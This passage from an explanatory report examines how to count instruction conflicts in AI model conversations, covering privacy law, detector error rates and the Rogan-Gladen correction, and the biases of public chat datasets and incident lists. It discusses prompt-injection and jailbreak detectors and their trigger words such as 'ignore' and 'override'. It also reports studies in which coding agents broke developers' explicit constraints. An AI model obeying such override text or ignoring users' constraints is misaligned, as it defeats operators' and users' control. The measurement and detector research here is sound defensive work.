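The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data but not anonymous information. It generally allows a company to reuse personal data for statistics if it has suitable safeguards. Publishing a conflict rate is therefore unlikely to be illegal in itself, though the provider still has to process personal data lawfully to produce it.

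It is less clear whether a more detailed release is anonymous. Anthropic assesses its releases against three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link the data to information about the same person elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. Anthropic also uses the UK data protection regulator's concept of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone.

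A single percentage would pass these tests, but a table showing that one hospital's assistant had three conflicts about a particular drug might not. Anthropic's tests also cover disclosures about organisations, such as a company's unannounced plans, although Anthropic treats these as a matter of commercial confidentiality.

Privacy limits also depend on who controls the data. Under European law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Anthropic's privacy policy, in a copy on ConductAtlas, describes the company as a controller when people use Claude.ai for themselves. With a business product, the operator is usually the controller, so the provider would normally need the operator's agreement before using the logs for its own study. The law therefore makes business traffic, which the published Clio results left out, the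 hardest to study.

### Letting somebody read the text

To address this, a provider could recruit a panel of users who agree to let researchers read their conversations, then check the classifier's labels against those conversations. Anthropic does something more limited in its interview studies, where it may combine participants' answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Panel members could also remove personal details before sharing their conversations. OpenAI released a model to do this in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), and anyone can run it on their own machine.

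A panel of volunteers would be better for checking a classifier than for estimating the base rate. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a conflict, 10,000 panel conversations would contain about ten, but the count could range from 4 to 17 by chance. Volunteers may also use AI differently from other users. For conflicts between operators and users, both parties would have to agree to share the conversation, because the operator wrote one of the conflicting instructions. A customer of the shoe shop can share their own messages but can't consent on behalf of the shop.

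Another remedy is for auditors to read a few hundred randomly chosen conversations on the provider's own machines and publish only how often they agreed with the classifier. Anthropic's staff did much the same when they read 200 conversations to check Clio's summaries, so Anthropic has already made an exception to its ban on reading conversations for research. The Imperial College researchers tested whether the published results exposed anyone, not whether the results were accurate.

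Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. But customer data remains off limits, so even outsiders with this much access can't check a conflict count against the conversations. Changing that would require new permissions, and probably new customer terms, rather than new technology.

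The most promising remedy for business traffic is for operators to count conflicts in their own logs. They can often read the text lawfully, they know what they meant by their system prompts, and some already have staff cleared to review sensitive records.

Anthropic is building much of the necessary infrastructure for another purpose, detecting serious misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores prompts and replies in the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys the customer controls. Metz reports that Anthropic planned to begin rolling out an early version on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for signs of misuse such as cyberattacks or stolen passwords. If it finds something, the customer gets the details and Anthropic gets an alert without the underlying text. OpenAI's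 Private Safety Processing, previewed in August, similarly returns only a limited signal about the type of risk.

Neither company has said that its system will look for instruction conflicts. If one of the systems did look for them, each operator could check a sample of the flagged conversations and send back only a total. In the invented example, 200 operators would each report three conflicts, and the provider would recover the 600 conflicts that the size threshold deleted. If every operator added its own privacy noise at ε = 1 before reporting, the combined noise would be about 1.4 × √200, or 20, roughly 3% of the total.

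Such a count would need a shared definition and classifier, or the 200 totals wouldn't be comparable. Operators would also need a reason to take part. A shop might not want its provider to know how often the assistant ignored the shop's rules, and a company with a badly written system prompt could decline. The provider could make operators less likely to decline by making the count a standard part of the service and publishing only the sum, but it would still have to trust their totals because it could no longer read the logs.

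## How detector errors distort counts of rare conflicts

An operator that counts conflicts in its own logs avoids the size thresholds, but its software still has to recognise a conflict. So do a provider's classifier and a program that searches the public web. The two counting views differ on where to look, but both rely on automated detectors, and when conflicts are rare, false alarms can make up most of a detector's count.

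### One conflict in 10,000

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a conflict, and a detector has a sensitivity of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. A million conversations then include 100 conflicts, of which the detector flags 83. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,900 conversations without a conflict, or about 4,000. In total, it flags about 4,083 conversations, or 0.41%. Only about 2% of these flags are correct, so counting every flag as a conflict would give a rate about 40 times the true one.

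Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave these two error rates in 2026 for a coding-agent classifier that looks for unauthorised actions, not for instruction conflicts. The 83% sensitivity was measured on only 52 cases, all of which people had already noticed. Such cases may also be easier for a classifier to catch, so 83% could be too high. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%.

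The same calculation works for any detector. Let p be the true conflict rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The flagged share q is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the harmless share times the false positive rate:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Precision, the share of flags that are real, is p × s ÷ q. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same two formulas for medical tests, where a familiar problem is that most positive results from a decent test for a rare disease are false.

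### Running the calculation backwards

If we know the detector's error rates, we can work out the true rate from the flagged share. Multiplying out the formula gives q = f + p × (s − f). Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way. Researchers have recently begun using it for language models that grade text. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates the two error rates from examples that people have labelled.

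In the worked example, the correction gives

(0.40826% − 0.4%) ÷ (0.83 − 0.004) = 0.01%,

which is exactly one in 10,000. But it comes out right only because we invented the error rates and so know them perfectly. A real provider would have to estimate them.

Suppose the provider tests its detector on 10,000 harmless conversations and it flags 40. The estimate is 0.4%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.004 × 0.996 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.12 percentage points

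either way. That margin is twelve times the conflict rate the provider is trying to measure. The table shows what happens at several true rates. The last column gives the corrected rate if the provider's test put the false positive rate anywhere from 0.28% to 0.52%, when it was really 0.4%.

| True conflict rate | Share flagged | Flags that are real | Flagged share ÷ true rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
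| 20% | 16.9% | 98% | 0.85 | 19.9% to 20.1% |
| 1% | 1.23% | 68% | 1.2 | 0.85% to 1.15% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 17% | 4.8 | −0.05% to 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 0.41% | 2% | 41 | −0.14% to 0.16% |
| 0.0001% | 0.40% | 0.02% | 4,000 | −0.15% to 0.15% |

The correction works well in the top two rows and fails in the bottom three. A conflict rate can't be negative, so a negative result means the estimated error rates are wrong for the data. A positive result can be just as wrong, but the error is harder to notice.

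With the two invented conflict rates from the start, this detector would flag 0.48% of conversations if the rate were one in 1,000 and 0.40% if it were one in a million. The difference is smaller than the margin of error on the false positive rate, so the provider couldn't tell which rate applied.

When conflicts are common, the raw count is slightly too low because misses outnumber false alarms. With these error rates, that happens once more than about 2.3% of conversations contain a conflict. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security vulnerabilities in add-on packages for AI agents, shows how little detector errors can distort the count of a common problem. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5%, close to the one in the example, and a much higher false positive rate of 5.8%. But it flagged 26.1% of the packages, and correcting for errors raised that only to 26.5%, because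 the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out.

### Why a bigger scan doesn't help

Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which shows where the uncertainty comes from. If the provider scans n conversations, and has tested the detector on m real conflicts and r harmless conversations, the variance is

The share of conversations that contain an instruction conflict can be estimated by correcting a detector's flag rate for its errors. The estimate is p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f), where q is the share of conversations flagged, s is the share of real conflicts the detector flags, and f is the share of conflict-free conversations it wrongly flags. If q, s and f are measured on independent random samples of n conversations, m known conflicts and r known conflict-free conversations, the variance of the estimate is approximately [q(1 − q) ÷ n + p² × s(1 − s) ÷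 m + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ r] ÷ (s − f)². When conflicts are rare, p is close to zero, so uncertainty about s adds little to the variance, while uncertainty about f counts almost in full.

The three terms give the variance from the scan, the sensitivity estimate and the false positive rate estimate. When conflicts are rare, p² is tiny, so measuring the sensitivity on only 52 cases adds little variance. But (1 − p)² is almost 1, so it barely reduces the third term. With a scan of a million conversations and a test on 10,000 harmless ones, uncertainty in the false positive rate accounts for about 99% of the variance.

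Scanning a hundred million conversations would shrink only the first term. People would have to check about 1.5 million harmless conversations to get the margin on the false positive rate down to 0.01 percentage points, the size of the conflict rate itself. In doing so they would find about 150 conflicts, which would give a better estimate than the detector could.

Small validation samples cause the same problem in medicine. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom tested positive. The raw rate is 5.3% and the corrected rate is 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the test's false positive rate on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

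*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) faced this problem when counting pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, where the rate was about one in 1,000. It warns that at that rate, unless a detector is nearly perfect, it produces more false cases than true ones, and the corrected count "becomes meaningless". The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that an initial search had picked out, where the rate was about a thousand times higher.

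A provider could do something similar by selecting the shoe shop's conversations that mention money, then looking for refund conflicts among those. That would give a usable conditional rate, but it would leave out the customer who writes only "my boots split, what can I do?", so the provider would still need to estimate what the first search missed.

### False alarms on harmless text

A false positive rate of 0.4% would be very good compared with published test results. Most of those tests are of prompt-injection detectors, which are usually small models that judge whether a text contains an attack.

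Some of these detectors rely heavily on trigger words. Planted instructions often contain words like "ignore" and "override", so a detector can do well in training by learning those words, with little use of the writer's intent. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a test called NotInject to expose this reliance. Its 339 harmless sentences each contain one, two or three trigger words, and one of them is a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

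*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts with trigger words, then retested the detectors after removing the trigger words.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
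| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

For ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, the words themselves caused most of the false alarms. Deepset flagged nearly everything either way.

General safety filters, which look for many kinds of harmful text, do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two of them, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none of its sentences. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. However, a general filter could get a perfect score on NotInject without looking for prompt injections at all.

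A detector can also score very well on a standard test and still wrongly flag a lot of unusual harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector in *PIDS-Bench* that reached an F1 of 0.988 on text like its training data, where it flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. It flagged 31% of another 872 harmless prompts, which came from public collections and touched on security, system prompts or similar subjects. Changing the threshold barely helped, because most of the detector's mistakes had high confidence scores.

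Shire and Kim also retrained the detector with 419 extra harmless examples that resembled attacks. The false positive rate then fell from 48% to 0.1% on harmless prompts that they had written themselves. It stayed at 31% on harmless prompts from public collections, so a developer who tested only on prompts they had written themselves would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

These are stress tests, and Shire and Kim say their rates don't predict what would happen in deployment. Most users aren't discussing prompt injection, but even the 1.2% rate for ordinary prompts is 120 times the conflict rate in the worked example. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found a false positive rate of 5.7% on text retrieved for a model to read, which is closer to what an agent would encounter. Most of the false alarms came from text that resembled instructions, such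 as technical documentation. False alarms like these also affect public-web counts, which is why Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 43% of their matches and Google had to filter out so many security articles.

Researchers who instead treated each of the model's refusals as a sign of an attack would still get false positives. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained to resist injections. One refused about 70% of 61 harmless samples containing trigger words, including documentation on how to "override default timeout values".

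### Different text, different error rate

The correction assumes that the error rates measured in a test also hold for the text being counted. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two public tests for agents with no attack present, so every output was harmless, and ran fifteen detectors on the outputs. The share wrongly flagged ranged from none to 93%.

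ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% and 67% of the tool outputs in two agent tests. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible attack score to a message that said only "Password updated." Using ProtectAI v2's false positive rate on web pages to correct a count of tool outputs would leave most of the false positives in the count and make prompt injection seem far more common than it is.

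Even if a detector got the level of conflicts wrong, it could still show whether they were becoming more common if its false positive rate stayed exactly the same. But if conflicts doubled in the worked example, from one in 10,000 to two, the number of flags would rise by only 2%. A rise in the false positive rate from 0.40% to 0.41% would add slightly more flags than that.

Small changes in the text can move the false positive rate by more than that. When Liu removed the field names from tool outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20% to 6.7%. An operator that changed how its database formatted results could appear to have eliminated most of its prompt injections.

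Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false positives, but their mistakes would probably overlap, because detectors trained on similar attacks tend to flag the same words. If each had a false positive rate of 0.4% and their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same harmless conversation only 0.0016% of the time, or 16 times in a million. Overlap would make the combined rate higher, so the provider would have to measure it, and measuring a rate that low would require an even larger test.

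### Asking a model to look for conflicts

An attack detector is the wrong tool for counting most instruction conflicts. It would be better to ask a language model whether two instructions are incompatible. ConInstruct (He et al., November 2025) tested something close to this by adding a prompt before each request that told the model to check for conflicts and ask for clarification if it found any. The test used 100 requests without a conflict and 100 with exactly one.

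| Model | Asked when there was a conflict | Asked when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84% | 22% |

Without the extra prompt, none of the models asked for needless clarification. The prompt made them notice conflicts and also imagine them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best F1 of the four, at about 82%. If its error rates were the same on traffic where one conversation in 10,000 contained a conflict, then in a million conversations it would flag 84 with real conflicts and about 220,000 without, so only one flag in 2,600 would be correct.

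This is probably too pessimistic for a modern detector. The four models date from 2024, and the test requests were unusually demanding, averaging 139 words with six types of requirement in each, which gave the models more chances to flag a conflict by mistake. The prompt also told the models how to handle a conflict, whereas a detector used for counting only has to label it. Still, for real conflicts to outnumber false alarms at a base rate of one in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.01%. That would be a very large improvement on 22%, even with better models and prompts, and nobody has published a test showing that a conflict detector can achieve it.

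### The conflicts that detectors miss

Misses matter less than false alarms in the worked example because we assumed the detector catches 83% of all conflicts. Real detectors catch some kinds of conflict and almost none of others.

Detectors do best on attacks that resemble their training data. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web agents, found that the detectors usually caught explicit instructions but did worse on other attacks. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, caught between 0% and 94% of the malicious text, depending on the attack. In Liu's tests, with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in one benchmark and 2% in another. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand examples from the first benchmark.

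A detector's sensitivity depends on the mix of attacks it faces, so researchers can't look up a single value and use it to correct the count. The mix in real deployments is part of what the count is meant to measure.

Detector performance can also vary by language. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested safety filters on about 80,000 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, and found them less effective outside English. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) found a similar drop for most detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. General-purpose GPT and Claude models stayed fairly steady across languages. Neither paper tested instruction conflicts, but a small, mostly English detector would probably report fewer conflicts in Khmer than in English even if the true rates were equal.

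Ordinary, polite conflicts may be the largest group that attack detectors miss. "Could I have my money back, please?" conflicts with the shoe shop's prompt but contains no signs of an attack. Suppose that a million conversations contain 1,000 conflicts, of which 990 are like this one and 10 are attacks. An attack detector with no false positives and a sensitivity of 83% would find about eight. Dividing by 0.83 would raise the estimate to ten, which is the correct number of attacks but 100 times too low as a count of all conflicts. The correction can't account for a type of conflict that the sensitivity test didn't include.

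An AI judge can record a problem and still leave it out of the count if it has no suitable category for it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each test conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about shopping cart or order confirmation mistakes and filed 113 of them under brand voice.

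Some of these cases are close to instruction conflicts. In one, the customer asks what is in the cart, says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To spot the problem, the judge has to compare the last message with the cart's contents, since neither looks alarming by itself.

The automatic check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use the judge's scores. In one batch, it passed all 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a check flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives zero if the false positive rate is zero and a negative number otherwise, however many defects there are.

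### Reading both piles

The best remedy is for people to read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations, wherever privacy rules let them. If F is the share of conversations flagged, a the share of the flagged sample that is real, and b the share of the unflagged sample that contains a conflict the detector missed, then

conflict rate = F × a + (1 − F) × b.

This doesn't require error rates from another company or another kind of text, because people have checked the detector on the same traffic the provider is counting.

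Reading every flagged conversation would be enough to remove the fortyfold error. The worked example has 4,083 of them, so one person reading one a minute could finish in 68 hours and find the 83 real conflicts.

The unflagged pile is much harder to measure. It holds 17 conflicts among almost a million conversations, so someone who read 1,000 of them would most likely find none. That result would only put an upper limit on the share of conversations that contain a conflict. If the share is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Someone who finds none in n conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

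| Unflagged conversations read, none with a conflict | Upper limit on the share | Missed conflicts in a million, at most | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 17 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

After reading every flagged conversation and 1,000 unflagged ones, the provider would know that the million conversations contained at least 83 conflicts and probably no more than about 3,100. That would put the rate between one in 12,000 and one in 325 (about 0.3%), which is a wide range but rules out a rate of one in a million.

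The rule of three also applies to tests of detectors. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless tool outputs in Liu's two agent tests, but its false positive rate on such text could still be as high as 3/1,872, or 0.16%, which is 16 times the conflict rate in the example. Zhang and colleagues use the rule to bound sensitivity instead. The automatic check caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be as high as 13%.

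Pinterest uses a more refined version of this method every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Pinterest samples more of the items that a model scores as risky, then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. An item with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten items, and one with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000. The model's scores affect which items Pinterest examines, but inaccurate scores don't bias the estimate.

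The method saves a lot of reading if the score predicts conflicts well. If most conflicts are of a kind that the score does not detect, the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally it will be much too high, because a single conflict found in the low-risk group counts as 10,000.

A language model labels most of Pinterest's sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as having people do it. Before launching a measurement, the company compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people, and it keeps checking afterwards. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the worked example, the false positive rate is 98% of the measured rate, so the correction would be needed but wouldn't help. Pinterest has published its method but not the levels it finds.

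Human readers also make mistakes, which matter most in the unflagged conversations. When Shire and Kim had two people label 200 of their deliberately awkward prompts, the two disagreed about whether one prompt was harmless. Ordinary conversations should be easier to label, but if readers wrongly saw a conflict in even 0.5% of them, they would report 150 conflicts in a sample of 30,000 that probably contained one or none. Every conflict found in the unflagged conversations therefore needs a second and perhaps a third reader, which is feasible because there should be few of them.

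All of this effort is needed because the conflicts are rare. If 20% of a coding agent's sessions contained a conflict, as in the earlier invented example, people could estimate the rate to within 2.5 percentage points by reading 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, without a detector.

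## Who is missing from public conversation datasets and incident reports

Reading 1,000 sessions gives a good estimate only if they are a random sample of real use, and outsiders can't draw one. They have to work with conversations that people donated or shared and with reports of things that went wrong, because web pages and published prompts don't include users' requests. But the reasons a conversation becomes public often affect how likely it is to contain a conflict.

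### A million chats from free websites

The two best-known collections both began in April 2023 by offering free chatbots in return for data. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations from a website they ran until that August. Visitors could chat with one of 25 models or put the same question to two and compare the answers, and the researchers published regular rankings to keep people interested. Nobody had to register, and accepting the terms of use counted as consent. The data came from about 210,000 IP addresses. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4.

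*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, collected over just more than a year. People had these conversations with two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, hosted on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Before chatting, visitors had to agree to the collection and release of their conversations and then confirm their agreement.

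Neither dataset can contain a conflict like the shoe shop's, because the researchers were the operators and they offered general-purpose chatbots with no refund policy. An LMSYS record holds the conversation, the model's name, the language and the result of an automatic content check. A WildChat turn consists of the user's request, the conversation so far and the reply. Neither includes tool outputs, unless a user pasted some in. Both datasets can show users contradicting themselves or asking for things the provider forbids.

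WildChat probably overrepresents forbidden requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that a free chatbot with no login may have attracted people on lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model with explicit or prohibited content. (More than a quarter of the IP addresses were in Russia or China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT.) *Trust No Bot* (2024) also warns that the set-up may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests.

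Zhao and colleagues' figures fit this. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic. The researchers also searched for seven well-known jailbreak prompts and found them 9,845 times. If each was in a separate conversation, these prompts alone would create conflicts in nearly 1% of conversations. Yet at most 1,297 users sent them, about 0.6% of the total, and one prompt appeared 3,903 times from only 211 users, so a few hundred enthusiasts could largely determine the conflict rate of the whole dataset.

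The later version, WildChat-4.8M, has the opposite problem. It runs to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public release includes only conversations that the filters didn't flag as toxic, which must remove many jailbreaks. Researchers also filter the data themselves. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which used the earlier version, excluded conversations where the chatbot refused immediately, along with those tagged as adversarial or explicit. This suited a study of failures that users don't see. But a chatbot that correctly handles a conflict with the provider's rules often refuses immediately, so a conflict count from that sample would be too low.

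A small group of users also accounts for much of the later version. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 addresses (0.2% of the total) that accounted for 677,000 conversations (21%). It also found huge spikes in daily traffic late in the period, so it used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that didn't look like conversation. The same study had a better sample, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but outsiders can't check it because the data can't be released.

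Tamkin and colleagues compared LMSYS and WildChat with conversations on Claude.ai. LMSYS had more conversations testing the models' abilities and limits, and WildChat had many requests for image-generator prompts. People who test a model's limits are staging conflicts, much like the security testers in Anthropic's API traffic. The comparison left out business customers, so Claude.ai isn't a neutral standard either.

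Even simple measurements of these datasets depend on how conversations are classified. Tamkin and colleagues classified 15% to 25% of conversations in each of the three datasets as coding, while Zhao and colleagues' classifier put the share at 6.7% in a sample of English WildChat conversations. Classifiers that differ this much on coding are unlikely to produce consistent counts of instruction conflicts.

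### Shared links and public posts

Newer collections cover more companies' products. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude made public through shared links. These users were talking to the actual products, so the models had whatever standing instructions their companies had given them. The shared pages also keep citations and some of the models' visible reasoning. A citation shows which page a search tool found, but not necessarily the text the model read, so a planted instruction could still be missing from the dataset.

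People presumably share chats they found useful, funny or outrageous. A chat in which the chatbot broke its own rules might be all three, but few people would post a polite refusal or a dispute about a medical bill. It's hard to say whether these habits raise or lower the proportion of shared conversations that contain a conflict.

The mix of products is also lopsided. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counted 129,584 conversations in a language-filtered version of ShareChat, of which 94,086 came from ChatGPT and 911 from Claude. If somebody read all 911 and found no conflict, the rate among shared Claude chats could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. The study also warns that ShareChat and WildChat differ in collection method, geography and model versions, so a difference between their conflict rates would have several possible explanations.

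*GrokSet* (2026) collected public threads on the social network X in which people called on the chatbot Grok. Several people can give Grok instructions in the same thread, so their instructions can conflict. But these users are writing for an audience, and some of them want to see what they can make Grok say.

### Coding agents leave better records

Public records are much better for coding agents, because programmers often publish their work along with its history. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who install a logging tool from the company Entire and save the logs to public projects. The logs include the developer's requests, the agent's tool calls and their results, so a reader can compare a user's instruction with the text of a file or web page.

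About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. People who build software for logging agents may well use agents differently from everyone else, and filtering can increase their share of the data. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) narrowed the first release to 716 sessions, mostly by keeping only English-language sessions in which Claude Code had written all the code. A random sample of those would have been about 31% from Entire's project.

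If sessions in Entire's project had a conflict rate of 30% and all others had 10%, the overall rate would be 13.2% in the full dataset and 16.2% in the filtered pool. The study limited Entire's influence by taking one session from each project in turn, up to four per project, which gave 100 sessions from 41 projects. However, this method gives a project with four sessions as much weight as one with 400.

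SWE-chat also lacks sessions whose results the developer threw away, because the tool saves logs only with committed code. Baumann and colleagues worked out how much this could matter for their success scores, which average 73.2 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions were missing and had scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. The same reasoning gives limits for a conflict rate. If 10% of the recorded sessions had a conflict and another 10% of all sessions were missing, the true rate would be

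0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × x,

where x is the unknown rate in the missing sessions. The result is 9% if none of them had a conflict and 19% if all of them did. Agents that get stuck between two instructions may be especially likely to produce work that people throw away, so the truth could be towards the upper end.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoided this gap by collecting logs without asking anyone to volunteer. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, runs coding agents on its own servers and shows their logs to anyone who opens a public project. The researchers checked about 1.9 million projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and collected every session they could find, including failures.

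AgentLogs leaves out private projects and agents that run on developers' own machines, and 98.8% of its recorded runs come from GitHub's Copilot agent. The session records often lack the custom instruction files that hold a project's standing rules, though the rules may appear in the log if the agent opened the file. Without the rules, nobody can see that a request broke one. The mix of sessions also changes over time. Over two weeks in late 2025, 65% of sessions were requests for code review, which were rare at other times. An overall conflict rate could therefore have moved sharply even if no developer changed their habits.

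| Dataset | Size | How conversations got in | Text returned by tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | Visitors accepted a free site's terms | No |
| WildChat, first full release | 1.04 million conversations | Visitors agreed twice | No |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | Users made a link public | Citations only |
| @GrokSet | 182,707 threads | People posted on X | No |
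| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions | Developers installed a logging tool | Yes |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 sessions | GitHub showed the logs publicly | Yes |

None of these collections covers businesses' assistants like the shoe shop's. Researchers can give less weight to an overrepresented group, such as Entire's developers, but weighting cannot supply a rate for a group with no conversations in the data. Richards and colleagues cite two other studies of coding agents that left out the text a reader would need to find a conflict. A Microsoft study of 13.5 million Copilot conversations published only totals, and TraceLab, a dataset of 4,265 conversations, was released without the prompts or the agents' output.

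### Eighteen inconsistent instructions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting conflicts in public conversations. The researchers combined the first release of SWE-chat with sessions that developers exported using another tool, SpecStory, which gave 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent did. A second pass removed nearly half as poorly supported, leaving 16,118 episodes. They then used GPT-5.4 to label what went wrong in each and why.

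In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint set by the developer. The researchers originally had a separate label for episodes caused by inconsistent instructions, but merged it into a broader category because it applied to only 0.11% of episodes, or about 18. If no session had more than one of these episodes, that is roughly one session in 1,100.

The study counts only episodes in which the developer objected, so it does not show that conflicts are rare. A developer who asks for two incompatible things and gets one of them may not notice, or may quietly fix the code. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such cases.

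The method would also miss many conflicts between a developer's instructions and those in a file. To save space, the researchers kept only the beginning and end of long agent turns, which could remove a rule in the middle of a tool's output before GPT-5.4 read it. The second pass also rejected claims that depended on project files missing from the log. GPT-5.4's labels for the cause matched human judgements in only 72% of cases, so an estimate as small as 0.11% could easily be several times too high or too low.

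Some of the broken constraints may have been conflicts too. About 2.4% of episodes happened because an agent followed a default habit instead of the developer's request, for example by adding checks to a script that was supposed to stay minimal. The logs don't show where the habit came from. If an operator's system prompt had told the agent to always add checks, this would be a conflict between operator and user, but if the habit came from training, no written instruction conflicted with the developer's.

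### From event to catalogue

Incident lists collect failures rather than conversations. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news reports, and its editors review submissions from the public. The OECD's incident monitor searches news articles automatically. Both are useful for finding examples of harm.

For an instruction conflict to appear on such a list, somebody has to notice that something went wrong and recognise a conflict as the cause. They then have to report it, a news outlet or company has to publish the report, and an editor or a program has to add it to the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people notice 10% of conflicts, recognise 20% of those, and report 10% of the ones they recognise. Publishers cover 20% of the reports, and the list includes half of what they publish. The share of conflicts that reaches the list is

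0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. Twenty entries would then represent 100,000 conflicts. If each of the five shares were twice as high, the same 20 entries would represent only 3,125. Nobody has measured any of these shares for instruction conflicts.

An incident list also has no denominator. It doesn't record the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so readers can't tell whether 20 entries came from a million uses or a trillion. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested.

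Incident lists are very unlikely to include conflicts that a model handles correctly. If a shop's assistant declines a refund, for example, there is no incident to report. We could therefore learn something about mishandled conflicts from an incident list, but very little about how often conflicts occur.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

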